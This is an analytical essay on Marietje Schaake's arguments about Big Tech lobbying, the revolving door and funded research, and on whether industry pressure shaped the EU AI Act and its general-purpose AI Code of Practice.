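# Marietje Schaake on Big Tech lobbying and industry influence over AI policy

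## Who Marietje Schaake is and what she argues about lobbying

Marietje Schaake is a Dutch former politician who works on technology policy at Stanford University. She argues that technology companies have taken over so much of what governments used to do that they now shape the laws meant to restrain them. She calls this shift of power the "tech coup", and her book of that name came out in September 2024.

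Schaake sat in the European Parliament from 2009 to 2019 for the liberal party D66. In the Rockefeller Foundation's *Marietje Schaake on Unchecked AI as a Threat to Democracy*, she recalls that technology was a marginal subject there when she arrived, and that she went to hacker conferences to keep up with it. At Stanford she became international policy director of the Cyber Policy Center and a fellow of the Institute for Human-Centered AI. Social Europe's profile *Marietje Schaake* also lists a seat on the executive committee of the UN's advisory body on AI. She has written a column for the Financial Times, and in 2023 she was special adviser to Margrethe Vestager, then the EU commissioner for competition and digital policy. She knows the lawmaking from the inside, but she is not a neutral observer of it, because she was advising the European Commission, which had drafted the AI Act, while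 companies were lobbying over the text.

The AI Act is the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024 and amended in 2026. Lobbying is paid or organised effort to influence what lawmakers and officials decide. The revolving door is the movement of people between public office and jobs in the industry that office regulates. Framing is setting the terms in which people discuss a policy choice, for example as regulation against innovation. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler, who formalised the theory of capture, argued that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal study, interprets this as a tendency that does not make all regulation futile. It adds that the tendency is stronger where technology changes fast, where companies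 know much more than their regulators, and where a few firms hold most of the resources. Schaake bases her account of the technology industry on the same conditions.

### The tech coup, step by step

In *Resisting the Tech Coup* (Hendrix, 2024), Schaake describes the "coup" as an erosion of democratic governments' power in favour of a whole ecosystem of companies. For the most part, it is not a single event. Some of these companies are small. In Stanford HAI's interview *The Tech Coup* (2024), she points to NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware gives any buyer with enough money the reach of an intelligence service, and to Elon Musk deciding who in Ukraine may use his Starlink satellite connections. Neither example is about lobbying, which she treats as one of the ways companies use power they already hold.

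Companies first gained that power by gathering data, computing power, capital and talent on a scale that she calls unprecedented in Project Syndicate's *Marietje Schaake Says More…*. Their products are also hard to regulate because they are opaque and change constantly. Lawmakers meanwhile held back, which Schaake attributes partly to the promises that come with each new wave of technology. She gives the example of a summit she attended on Richard Branson's private island, where enthusiasts for blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, promised to empower the powerless by cutting out intermediaries. She told Hendrix that with each wave, the public has heard that rules would only spoil the benefits and that places with rules, such as the EU, would fall behind.

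Tech companies then spend some of the money on persuasion. The most visible part is lobbyists in capital cities, but Schaake also includes the sponsorship of universities and think tanks, because it shapes how people think about technology. Her definition of lobbying is broader than the one in any law that requires companies to disclose their lobbying spending.

Governments have been losing the ability to judge what companies tell them. When a public authority hands a function to a contractor, it gradually stops understanding how that function works. The company can then sell it another product to make up for the lost knowledge, which deepens the dependence. Schaake described a Dutch example to Stanford HAI, in which part-time city councillors had to decide whether to allow very large data centres on their land. They were dealing with billion-dollar companies that brought lawyers, accountants,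 consultants and PR firms. Big technology companies often bid for such projects under another name, she says, so a council may not even know whom it is dealing with, and nothing obliged the companies to disclose how much energy and water they would use. The councillors heard a great deal about the benefits but had no way to assess the drawbacks.

Schaake told Project Syndicate that lobbyists, "not independent experts", typically frame the debate about technology. She said they tell lawmakers that the industry will cure cancer and solve climate change, and present regulation as an obstacle. Chief executives have made similar arguments about regulation. Jones (2025) reported in *As EU cracks down on AI* that several of them argued at a summit in Paris in July 2025 that regulation was not the best route to safe AI for now. The head of the cloud company DigitalOcean said firms still needed three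 to five years to innovate.

Schaake concedes that regulation can limit innovation. Asked in Rosen's *Q&A with Marietje Schaake on the Tech Coup and Trump* how policymakers might change the story, she said she would love to hear political leaders admit that "sometimes regulation must curb innovation" to protect civil liberties, national security or the rule of law. In her view, an innovative economy is not a government's end goal. If rules do sometimes curb innovation, the companies' framing is not simply false, and her complaint is that it puts innovation above all other values and leaves them out of the discussion. She had made a related point in a late 2023 column, *The route to AI regulation is fraught*, which Today in the Markets reposted. There she dismissed the idea that one can be for or against regulation as such, since the fights that matter are over its direction and the trade-offs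 people will accept.

The framing may work better on governments than on voters. In *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?*, Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues (2025) report a survey in six countries in which citizens did not favour deregulation or letting AI innovation go unchecked. That fits Schaake's picture of an industry that talks mainly to people in power. It also fits other explanations, such as that ministers, unlike survey respondents, have to worry about growth figures.

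AI is the latest stage in this sequence, and the big companies enter the contest over AI law with the money, knowledge and political access they won in earlier stages. Schaake says they hold so much data that they can use it to develop new services and train AI models, and that they pay for the talent that will build the next technology. In Albergotti's *Former European Parliament member and tech critic talks AI* (2024), she said that governments asking these companies what to do next is itself an illustration of the tech coup.

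Schaake supports some parts of this argument better than others. She has concrete cases for the loss of public knowledge, and the data centres are a good one. Her evidence that lobbyists set the terms of debate is mostly her own experience, which is long and first-hand but cannot show that a lobbyist's phrase changed a legislator's vote. Showing that would require the drafting history of a particular law.

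### "We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation"

Schaake first made much of this argument to a wide audience in a 2023 Financial Times column, *We need to keep CEOs away from AI regulation*, which Today in the Markets reposted. That spring Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had testified before the US Senate and welcomed regulation, and senators had asked him to suggest people who might run a national AI regulator. Schaake thought this deference absurd. Executives were arguing that they were best placed to regulate their own technology, and she had already heard that argument from Mark Zuckerberg about social media and Sam Bankman-Fried about cryptocurrency.

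Schaake asks the reader to imagine the head of JPMorgan telling Congress that financial products are too complex for lawmakers to understand, so banks should decide for themselves how to prevent money laundering, detect fraud and set the ratio of liquid funds to loans. She says he would be "laughed out of the room", and angry constituents would bring up the financial crisis. She argues that businesses cannot write disinterested rules because they are not independent and cannot create a power to counter their own.

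The comparison is effective, though more so against some targets than others. Altman had asked for government regulation, which the imaginary banker does not want. Real banking rules also let many large banks calculate part of their own capital requirements with internal models, but supervisors must approve the models and can inspect the books. The banking case therefore supports having a strong supervisor with access to information. It is weaker evidence on whether executives should take part in policy discussions.

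Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, fits the comparison more closely. He maintained that only the companies were equipped to develop guardrails for AI, because governments lack the expertise. Schaake replies that lawmakers regulate farming, crime fighting and the prescribing of medicine without being experts in them, and that complexity should push them to take responsibility. If outsiders know too little about AI, she adds, one reason is that companies keep the relevant information to themselves, so the first job is to break that monopoly. This second argument is stronger because it addresses the lack of expertise that Schmidt raised. The farming example shows that non-experts have the authority to make rules, which Schmidt need not deny, but it doesn't show that they would make good ones, and a legislature that regulates medicines can draw on agencies full of pharmacologists.

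The most contested passage concerns a recent letter, signed by Altman and others, that compared AI's threat to human survival with that of nuclear war. Schaake noted that virtually none of the executives who signed it had changed what they were doing, although they could slow down or stop. She wrote that perhaps framing the debate about guardrails "is the actual goal". She also cited critics who thought the attention to a distant catastrophe overshadowed work on the discrimination and bias that AI systems were already causing.

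But scientists also signed the letter, which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published in May 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, were near the top of the list. Neither had an AI product to sell, and neither could have halted OpenAI's work by changing his own behaviour. Their signatures make it hard to argue that the industry invented the fear of extinction to distract lawmakers. Executives may still have found a sincere scientific worry convenient, and Schaake's "perhaps" supports only this narrower claim.

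Observers disagreed about Altman's motives. A contributor to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, sat three feet from him throughout the testimony and came away thinking that his call for regulation was at least partly sincere. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the US Federal Trade Commission, offers an explanation that could apply even to an executive who believed every word of the extinction letter. In the AI Now Institute's *AI Giants Go on Charm Offensive to Avert Public Backlash*, she argues that public fear of AI has made it untenable for companies to oppose every rule, so their next best move is to get into "the driver's seat".

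### From lobbying governments to alliance with one

When the book came out, Schaake told Hendrix that foreigners underrated what American courts, federal agencies and state legislatures could do, and that the United States might still correct some of the wrongs of its hands-off years. She dropped this view within months of Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025.

She told Rosen that a tech coup was under way in the United States and that events might be "going beyond a coup", because Musk, with no democratic mandate, was taking over state institutions with a corporate agenda. She gave two examples of pressure on Europe. JD Vance, while running for vice-president, had threatened that the United States might not continue its security guarantees if the EU regulated more of Musk's companies. Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had asked Trump to treat EU competition fines as a trade barrier.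 In May she told the Dutch Senate that companies such as Meta were encouraging a trade war (*Positie Paper Deskundigenbijeenkomst Big Tech en de Weerbaarheid van de Democratische Rechtsstaat*, 2025, in Dutch).

By October, in Radsch and Schaake's *On European digital sovereignty and platform regulation with Marietje Schaake* (2025), a Brookings Institution podcast, she was calling the role that Trump gives to chief executives the logical next step in a long build-up of power. She says companies once pretended to make no political choices and wanted policymakers to leave them alone. Now "the alliances are so much more explicit", with company heads supporting the president and calling for his help when Europe fines or regulates them. Altman, who had asked for AI regulation, was now happy with a deregulatory White House. That reversal gives some support to her 2023 suspicion, although he may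 just have been adjusting to a new president.

The change makes influence harder to measure. A company that wants a European rule weakened can hire lobbyists in Brussels, which will leave some trace in public registers. If it asks the White House to threaten tariffs instead, it may leave no record there. It is also harder to tell who is using whom. Schaake says the Trump administration has a deregulatory and strongly anti-European agenda of its own, so it might well have attacked EU technology law without any prompting from Zuckerberg. She also notes that the administration's anger has been directed mainly at the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and that she hears much less criticism of the AI Act. Her best evidence of an alliance therefore concerns social media and competition fines, and bears less directly on AI rules.

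### The share of blame she gives to governments

Much of what Schaake describes is closer to a voluntary handover of power than to a "coup". She told Project Syndicate that democratic politicians of all stripes have abdicated their responsibility to a "mind-boggling" extent. Governments also gain from the arrangement. She told Stanford HAI that police forces that are not allowed to hack a suspect's phone hire a company to do it, and can then say that they do not hack. State and local governments in the United States are barred from discriminating between citizens on certain grounds, yet they buy software that does. In such cases officials "hide behind companies" to avoid accountability, without lobbyists having to persuade them.

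She is as hard on Europeans. The British government is "just a cheerleader for Big Tech", she said in the Brookings podcast, and European taxpayers subsidise Silicon Valley through their governments' contracts. She accused Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, of urging a commissioner not to talk about a competition case against Google, although competition was that commissioner's own portfolio. An article that she wrote with Max von Thun for Social Europe names Europe's "flawed competitiveness obsession" as a danger to its technological future, next to Trump and Big Tech. She was still pressing the theme in 2026, at an event on Big Tech and Europe's choices, Virtual Routes' *Who Governs AI?*

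Blaming governments this much complicates the case against lobbying. Where officials want what the companies offer, because it saves money or spares them a hard decision, they could pass the same weak law with little lobbying. Schaake doesn't have to choose between the two explanations, since a government that has given up its own expertise is also easier to lobby. But if lobbying is the main cause, laws should soften where companies lobbied hardest, whereas if governments are mainly yielding to their own worries about growth, laws should soften even where companies hardly lobbied at all.

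## What the records show about lobbying money, job moves and research funding

Schaake treats lobbyists, job moves and research money as parts of one effort, but governments record only some of it. Companies that lobby in Brussels and Washington must declare roughly how much they spend on lobbyists. Their gifts to universities seldom appear in those declarations, and most of what the public knows about job moves comes from journalists and campaign groups.

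### What companies have to declare

Companies that lobby EU institutions report their lobbying costs in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of organisations that try to influence those institutions. They must register before they can meet a commissioner or a senior official. Each year they estimate what they spent and publish the estimate as a range. The rules define lobbying broadly, so the estimate should include publicity campaigns and research commissioned to sway policy, as well as salaries. But each company gives only one total, so nobody can tell from it how much went on the AI Act. The register also leaves out the lobbying of national governments at home, although ministers from those governments approve most EU laws.

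American companies report more often, but on a narrower range of activities. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, they file every quarter and round their spending to the nearest $10,000. They list their lobbyists, the subjects and bills those lobbyists worked on, and the agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. They do not have to name the officials they met or describe what they asked for. A person generally counts as a lobbyist only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their working time for that client, so a chief executive who meets a dozen senators will usually not be listed. The reported spending excludes advertising aimed at voters.

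Some contacts leave almost no trace in either system. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, describes a dinner in September 2021, while EU lawmakers were negotiating the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank that Apple helps fund, invited the EU's justice commissioner to discuss cybersecurity and digital regulation with Apple. The conversation was off the record and no notes exist. The Atlantic Council confirmed the dinner and said it wanted to bring policymakers, industry leaders and experts together.

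### The totals

SOMO puts the 2025 spending of Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft on EU lobbying at more than €35 million. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, and its German counterpart LobbyControl put the whole digital industry's spending at €151 million a year. Adding the spending of companies and trade associations together risks counting some money twice, because the same five firms fund many of the associations.

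Either way, the sums are large for Brussels, where SOMO says Big Tech now has a bigger lobbying presence than finance, energy or chemicals. But they are tiny for the five companies, which together take in €35 million in less than 15 minutes. If lobbying works at all, it is well worth the money to them, and a fine or fee of this size would hardly discourage it.

Meta's quarterly reports of US federal lobbying for 2025 add up to about $26 million, well over half of what all five companies declared in Brussels. On a like-for-like basis, Meta's spending would probably be even larger relative to the Brussels total, because the European figures are supposed to include campaigns and commissioned research that the American ones omit.

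Election spending is separate from lobbying. In the United States, a super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports that Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election. That is about six times the five big firms' declared spending on EU lobbying. The paper also cites a super PAC backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and by Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry.

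AI companies do not all fund the same political causes. In February 2026, Anthropic announced a gift of $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The gift makes it harder to describe the industry as buying a single outcome, but it should not reassure Schaake much, because it means AI companies are helping to finance both sides of the argument about how to regulate them.

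### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), outside evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

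A company that makes frontier models proposed the conditions under which the government could stop it from releasing one, and it set a high threshold. This is close to what Schaake had in mind when she wrote that businesses cannot create a power to counter their own, although companies and campaign groups have long given legislators draft text, which lawmakers are free to reject.

The episode also shows how little the disclosure rules require. A reader of a quarterly report would learn that Anthropic had lobbied Congress on AI and roughly how much it spent, but would not see the draft. Critics could object to the wording only because somebody leaked it, and the company made concessions within days of their objections.

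### Job moves

Musk is Schaake's most dramatic example of a businessman in government, and the basic facts support her complaint about him. He led the administration's cost-cutting drive as a temporary government employee while still running his companies, some of which held large federal contracts, and the White House kept his financial disclosure confidential. His case is too unusual to show much about the ordinary revolving door.

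A more typical case is Cédric O, France's former junior minister for digital affairs, who later became an adviser to the French AI company Mistral and a shareholder in it. Birhane and colleagues found ten high-profile cases in the 100 news articles they analysed: six in the United States, three in Britain and his in France. Four of the ten involved officials who still owned part of a company while in office. The list doesn't show how common these moves are, because it includes only cases that reporters chose to cover. It also mixes different problems. An official who holds shares in a company has a conflict of interest when making decisions that affect it. A former minister who joins a company brings it contacts and knowledge of how government works, but his move doesn't show whether he did it any favours beforehand.

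The newest European dispute is over Jim Hagemann Snabe, who is both chairman of the German engineering company Siemens and the European Commission's first special envoy for industrial AI. The Commission appointed him on 3 June 2026 to advise von der Leyen and her technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, on how to get industry to use more AI. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had led the Greens' work on the AI rules, complained that Siemens had lobbied hard against those rules and would now help decide how Europe uses AI, as Haeck (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism*.

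Forty-one centre-left members then asked the Commission to publish Snabe's mandate, his declaration of interests and its own assessment of conflicts. *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports the Commission's defence. The post is unpaid and ends on 31 March 2027. Snabe agreed to suspend his seats on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and of C3.ai, a company that sells AI to businesses. The Commission saw no conflict in his role at Siemens. Its spokesperson said the Commission fully supported the AI Act and that Snabe "is there for the other side", meaning innovation.

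That is a fair description of the job, and someone who has run a software company and chaired a manufacturer probably knows more than most officials about why factories do or don't adopt AI. But it doesn't address the problem of Snabe's ties to Siemens, which spends at least €3.5 million a year on lobbying in Brussels, according to The Good Lobby (2026). The Good Lobby is one of four campaign groups that asked the Commission to revoke the appointment. The groups also objected to Snabe's seats on the boards of Bloom Energy, which supplies power equipment to data centres, and the investment fund Temasek, as Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026) notes in *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*.

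Borak (2026) reports in *EU defends naming Siemens chief Snabe as industrial AI adviser* that the Commission told lawmakers in August it could not release documents from its conflict-of-interest assessment because of privacy concerns. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, opened an inquiry on 10 September and asked the Commission to answer the groups' letter, unanswered since June. The case file, the European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026), lists transparency and the handling of conflicts of interest among the issues. Bertuzzi recalls that in 2015 the Ombudsman found the Commission had not dealt properly with similar concerns about Edmund Stoiber, a German politician who advised von der Leyen's predecessor.

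The weakest part of the Commission's position is its refusal to publish the assessment, because outsiders cannot check whether its safeguards are adequate. None of this shows that Snabe has steered any decision towards Siemens. Not all outside advisers come from industry, either. Schaake herself was a special adviser to a commissioner in 2023, when she already worked at Stanford. The critics' concern is that Snabe, unlike Schaake, chaired a company that the AI Act regulates while serving as an adviser.

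### Universities and think tanks

Schaake's worry about research money extends to Stanford, where she works. In *The Tech Coup* she cites a speech by Karen Maex, then rector of the University of Amsterdam, on the risk that technology companies' power in academia poses to academic freedom. The economist Luigi Zingales brought up the speech in *Can Democracy Coexist With Big Tech?*, an episode of Capitalisn't, the podcast on capitalism he co-hosts. He asked Schaake why she had gone to Stanford, which he called probably the place "most dominated by Big Tech", and whether anyone there had limited what she could say.

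She answered that she had wanted to understand the politics of Silicon Valley. She said no one had directly challenged her views, and thought that "people knew what they were getting". Organisers had sometimes added another speaker to balance her, which she considered healthy. She accepted that her view was in many ways a minority one at the university.

Schaake's experience is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that donors get critics silenced, but it is weaker evidence against subtler influence. She came to Stanford as a known critic with a political career behind her, whereas a doctoral student who needs a grant and computing power may avoid a topic without being told to. Birhane and colleagues list the arrangements that could have this effect: companies sponsor doctorates, co-finance grants, and pay high salaries to professors who go on publishing under their university's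 name. Companies also sponsor the leading conferences on the harms of algorithms, including the conference on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT), where Birhane and colleagues were still able to present this paper.

Experts on AI policy share the concern. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 of them for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Ten mentioned industry influence over academia, and 15 mentioned agenda-setting, which is close to what Schaake calls framing. These are informed opinions about where industry has influence, but the interviews could not measure how strong that influence is.

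Payments to think tanks and consultancies are easier to link to particular laws. SOMO reports that, before the Commission published its proposals for the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, Google paid for a study by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank. The think tank predicted that the new rules would reduce EU employment by two million jobs and output by €85 billion. A former chief competition economist of the Commission soon disputed the figures. Amazon, Google and a trade association they both belong to then commissioned further studies from economic consultancies, which warned that the rules would hurt innovation or growth. In a leaked memo, Google described a plan to "reset the political narrative" with the help of academics and think tanks.

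The Connected Commerce Council, which presents itself as a voice for small businesses, sent members of the European Parliament voting advice on behalf of a list of small firms. A lobbying firm ran the group, and Google paid for its EU work. When journalists called the listed firms, most did not remember signing anything. The council replied that it discloses its partnership with Google on its website, but this did not address the signatures.

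SOMO put its general charge to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft support. ITIF called the charge "reductive, intellectually insulting nonsense". It said it would have reached the same conclusions without the companies' funding, that it has sometimes criticised the companies, and that SOMO was attacking its funders to avoid engaging with its analysis. Oxera, a consultancy that wrote reports for Amazon, also said its conclusions were its own.

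ITIF makes a reasonable point, which SOMO partly accepts. SOMO allows that each organisation may believe its own analysis, but says companies fund organisations whose analysis will mostly support them. On this account, the money pays for more staff, reports and events on one side of a debate without having to change anybody's mind. A busy lawmaker may mistake that volume for a consensus. This charge is more plausible than bribery, but a reader still has to judge each study by its data and assumptions.

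### Counting capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to count these practices together. Seven researchers met weekly for ten months and drew up a list of 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and bribery to hyping a technology. They applied the list to 25 articles from their own collection and 75 Reuters articles about AI regulation from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025. They found 249 instances of these mechanisms. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 of the 100 articles, just ahead of complaints about red tape.

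The count is less reliable than it looks. Two people labelled each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which is an accepted method, but other readers might well have settled them differently. The results also varied by source, with lobbying appearing in 40% of the articles from the researchers' own collection and 3% of those from Reuters. The Reuters sample is fairer because nobody picked its articles as examples of capture, but a news agency will miss much of what lobbyists do in private.

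A bigger problem is how broadly the paper uses the word "capture". One of its largest categories consists of companies breaking or stretching existing laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. That may be serious misconduct, but a company that breaks a privacy law has not necessarily captured the privacy regulator, and a report of the regulator suing it would suggest that it hasn't. The paper also classes the claim that rules hamper innovation as a narrative that rationalises capture, though Schaake accepts that rules sometimes do hamper it. The paper is most useful as a catalogue of tactics, and its authors say it cannot show whether any of these tactics changed a regulation.

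### The case for lobbying

Companies have a good general defence of lobbying, which is that officials need their knowledge. An official deciding how a developer should test a large AI model needs to know what tests exist, what they cost and where they fail, and much of that knowledge is held by a few firms. *Law Proofing the Future* warns of capture but also observes that policymakers go to the companies because they recognise their own ignorance. If officials were banned from talking to the companies, they would write rules that nobody could follow. Schaake replies that governments should build their own expertise, which is sensible but takes years.

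Lobbying is also a right. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects petitions to the government, and the EU's founding treaty requires its institutions to hold a regular dialogue with associations and civil society. Companies employ people, pay taxes and bear the cost of rules, so it would be odd to bar only them from commenting on those rules.

The industry's critics also lobby. The four groups that wrote to the Commission about Snabe were trying to change an official decision, as was their right. Campaigners also depend on funders. Birhane's laboratory in Dublin takes grants from the MacArthur Foundation and Luminate, among others, and if money from Apple discredits ITIF's work, somebody could argue that these grants discredit hers. Unlike a company, a foundation does not usually stand to profit from the law in question, which is a reason to read company-funded work more carefully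 but not to ignore it.

This defence doesn't address the imbalance between companies and campaign groups. The right to petition doesn't entitle anyone to be the only one heard, and few campaign groups can commission numerous economic studies while a law is passing through Parliament. Exact comparisons are difficult, partly because non-commercial groups in the EU register declare their whole budget and their main funders, whereas companies declare lobbying costs.

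### From access to influence

Beyond reporting spending figures, SOMO says that the lobbying worked. Parliament dropped its demand for a full ban on advertising that tracks users, and the Digital Markets Act gained app store exceptions that Apple had sought. Yet that act and the Digital Services Act both passed in 2022 over the companies' objections. The concessions match what the companies asked for, but lobbying may not have caused them, since lawmakers may have had their own doubts about a full ban on tracking ads.

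Tracking how a draft changes after outsiders comment on it gives better evidence of influence than matching requests to results. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments to regulators, cites *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), in which Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee compared draft and final versions of more than 30 US federal rules with almost 1,700 comments sent in between. Agencies tended to change the rules in the direction business commenters wanted, but did not do the same for other groups. Businesses may simply have sent better evidence, but the comparison does show how the text changed, which spending totals and lists of meetings cannot. To show that AI companies have changed the law in their favor, Schaake needs successive drafts, the companies' requests, and some sign of why lawmakers changed their minds.

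## Did lobbying change the EU AI Act?

Comparing the successive published versions of the AI Act shows which of the companies' demands ended up in the text. The European Commission, the EU's executive, first proposes a law. The elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each settle on their own version. Negotiators from both meet in private, with the Commission present, to agree on a single text that both institutions must approve. Nobody publishes a record of these talks, called trilogues, so the public can see what changed but not who gave way or why.

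The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their use. It banned a few uses and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as screening job applicants. It had no rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, lawmakers had to fit such models into a law they were already negotiating.

### Altman's threat to leave Europe

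In May 2023, eight days after his Senate testimony, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. He withdrew the threat within two days. He worried that the law might class OpenAI's models as high-risk. OpenAI had already raised this concern privately in a paper it sent to EU officials in 2022, which Time magazine later published. The paper argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses.

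The final law largely takes OpenAI's view. It sets separate duties for general-purpose models and does not treat them as high-risk merely because somebody could use one to sort job applications. But this also follows from the Commission's original design, which regulated uses of AI, so lawmakers had a reason to agree with OpenAI even if they didn't fear losing ChatGPT. Altman's threat seems to have achieved little. Three weeks after he made it, Parliament voted for a version with new binding duties for the makers of general-purpose models.

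Schaake doubts that the big American companies would leave Europe. Early in Trump's second term she told the Danish magazine FARSIGHT that delaying products in Europe "can be posturing". She found it strange that companies blamed uncertainty about the rules, because a law makes obligations clear. Her argument was too generous to the AI Act, since the documents explaining how to comply with it were unfinished, and she was helping to write one of them.

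### The fight over general-purpose models

Parliament's version required makers of general-purpose models, then called foundation models, to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check their data for bias and lower their environmental impact. The companies turned to the Commission and the national governments. Vranken, a researcher at Corporate Europe Observatory, reports in the 2023 opinion piece *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI that year were with industry. For members of Parliament the figure was 66%, up from 56% in the previous four years. Google's chief executive met three commissioners in one day.

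European companies may have mattered more. Two startups building their own models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, pressed their governments to oppose binding duties. Cédric O, a former French minister who had gone to work with Mistral, helped start an open letter with René Obermann, the chair of the aircraft maker Airbus, and the investor Jeannette zu Fürstenberg. In it, 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and "technological sovereignty". In October 2023, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss AI. Afterwards, Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" that would include general-purpose AI.

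The trilogue broke down on 10 November. France, Germany and Italy then circulated a paper that rejected "un-tested norms" for foundation models and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". In *Why Europe Must Not Let AI Firms Put Profits Before People*, Kaljulaid (2023), a former president of Estonia, accused a handful of firms of holding the process hostage. She pointed out that the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which has 45,000 business members, wanted rules for these models. Without such rules, small firms that build products on somebody else's model could bear the legal burden without being able to fix the model. The three governments therefore sided with the few European businesses that made models over others that wanted the models regulated.

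In December the negotiators agreed on a compromise that kept the binding duties. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy on copyright, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes when its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the maker must also test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law leaves most of the detail of how to do this to codes of practice. Neither Parliament nor the Council had proposed such codes before the talks, and the idea apparently came from the three governments' paper. A company may refuse to sign a code, but it must then show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Mistral and its allies had failed to make the duties voluntary, but the codes gave the industry a second chance to influence what those duties would require.

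This is good evidence that lobbying affected the law. Named companies made a demand, three governments took it up, and part of it reached the final text. But France also had its own reasons. Mistral was its best hope of a domestic rival to OpenAI, and President Macron might have protected it without prompting from O. The appeal to European sovereignty looked weaker in February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a small investment in it, but that doesn't show Microsoft was behind Mistral's lobbying. Schaake was a Commission adviser in 2023 and had no vote in the talks.

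### Schaake helps to write the Code

She had a much larger part in the next stage, writing the first Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Commission's new AI Office appointed 13 unpaid independent experts to write it, and Schaake chaired one of the four working groups, which dealt with how companies manage risk internally. Nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting in September 2024. The experts published three drafts, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025, two months late.

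Meta complained in a confidential lobby paper that the second draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice was "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. Earlier drafts had told companies to treat large-scale discrimination, and manipulation that endangers democratic values, as systemic risks, but the third draft, published in March 2025, listed risks to fundamental rights and democracy only "for potential consideration" (Meyer, *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*, 2025). Schaake was one of the chairs who signed the letter accompanying the third draft (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

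Lawmakers who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. In their *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they wrote that making these checks voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement". Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's side, told Meyer he thought there was pressure from the United States. Schaake responded diplomatically in public, remarking on the letter's strong wording about the law's scope and saying the drafters looked forward to engaging further with everyone involved.

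The final Code partly reversed this. Companies that sign its safety chapter must consider risks to fundamental rights and society when identifying systemic risks, but only four risks always count as systemic: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Parliament's lead members on the Act said the compromise "retains core protections" despite intense lobbying.

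The campaign groups complained mainly about access. Kroet reports their finding in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that model makers, including 15 American companies, had dedicated workshops with the chairs. Campaigners, publishers and small firms were mostly limited to using emojis to vote on questions on an online platform. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) add in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading American companies met privately with the Commission near the end and were the only ones to see the latest text. Nemitz was a senior Commission official until 2025. A Commission spokesperson denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels".

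Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright, has since confirmed part of what the Commission denied. He writes that model makers had their own workshops, while everybody else met the chairs live at four large sessions where few people could speak. He thinks this was justified because the AI Act invites model makers to "participate" in drawing up a code and other groups only to "support the process". Model makers are also the ones who must obey the rules, and they know the technology best. Other groups could ask the chairs for separate meetings. The chairs did not need consensus, and Peukert says they adopted some rules that many participants had rejected.

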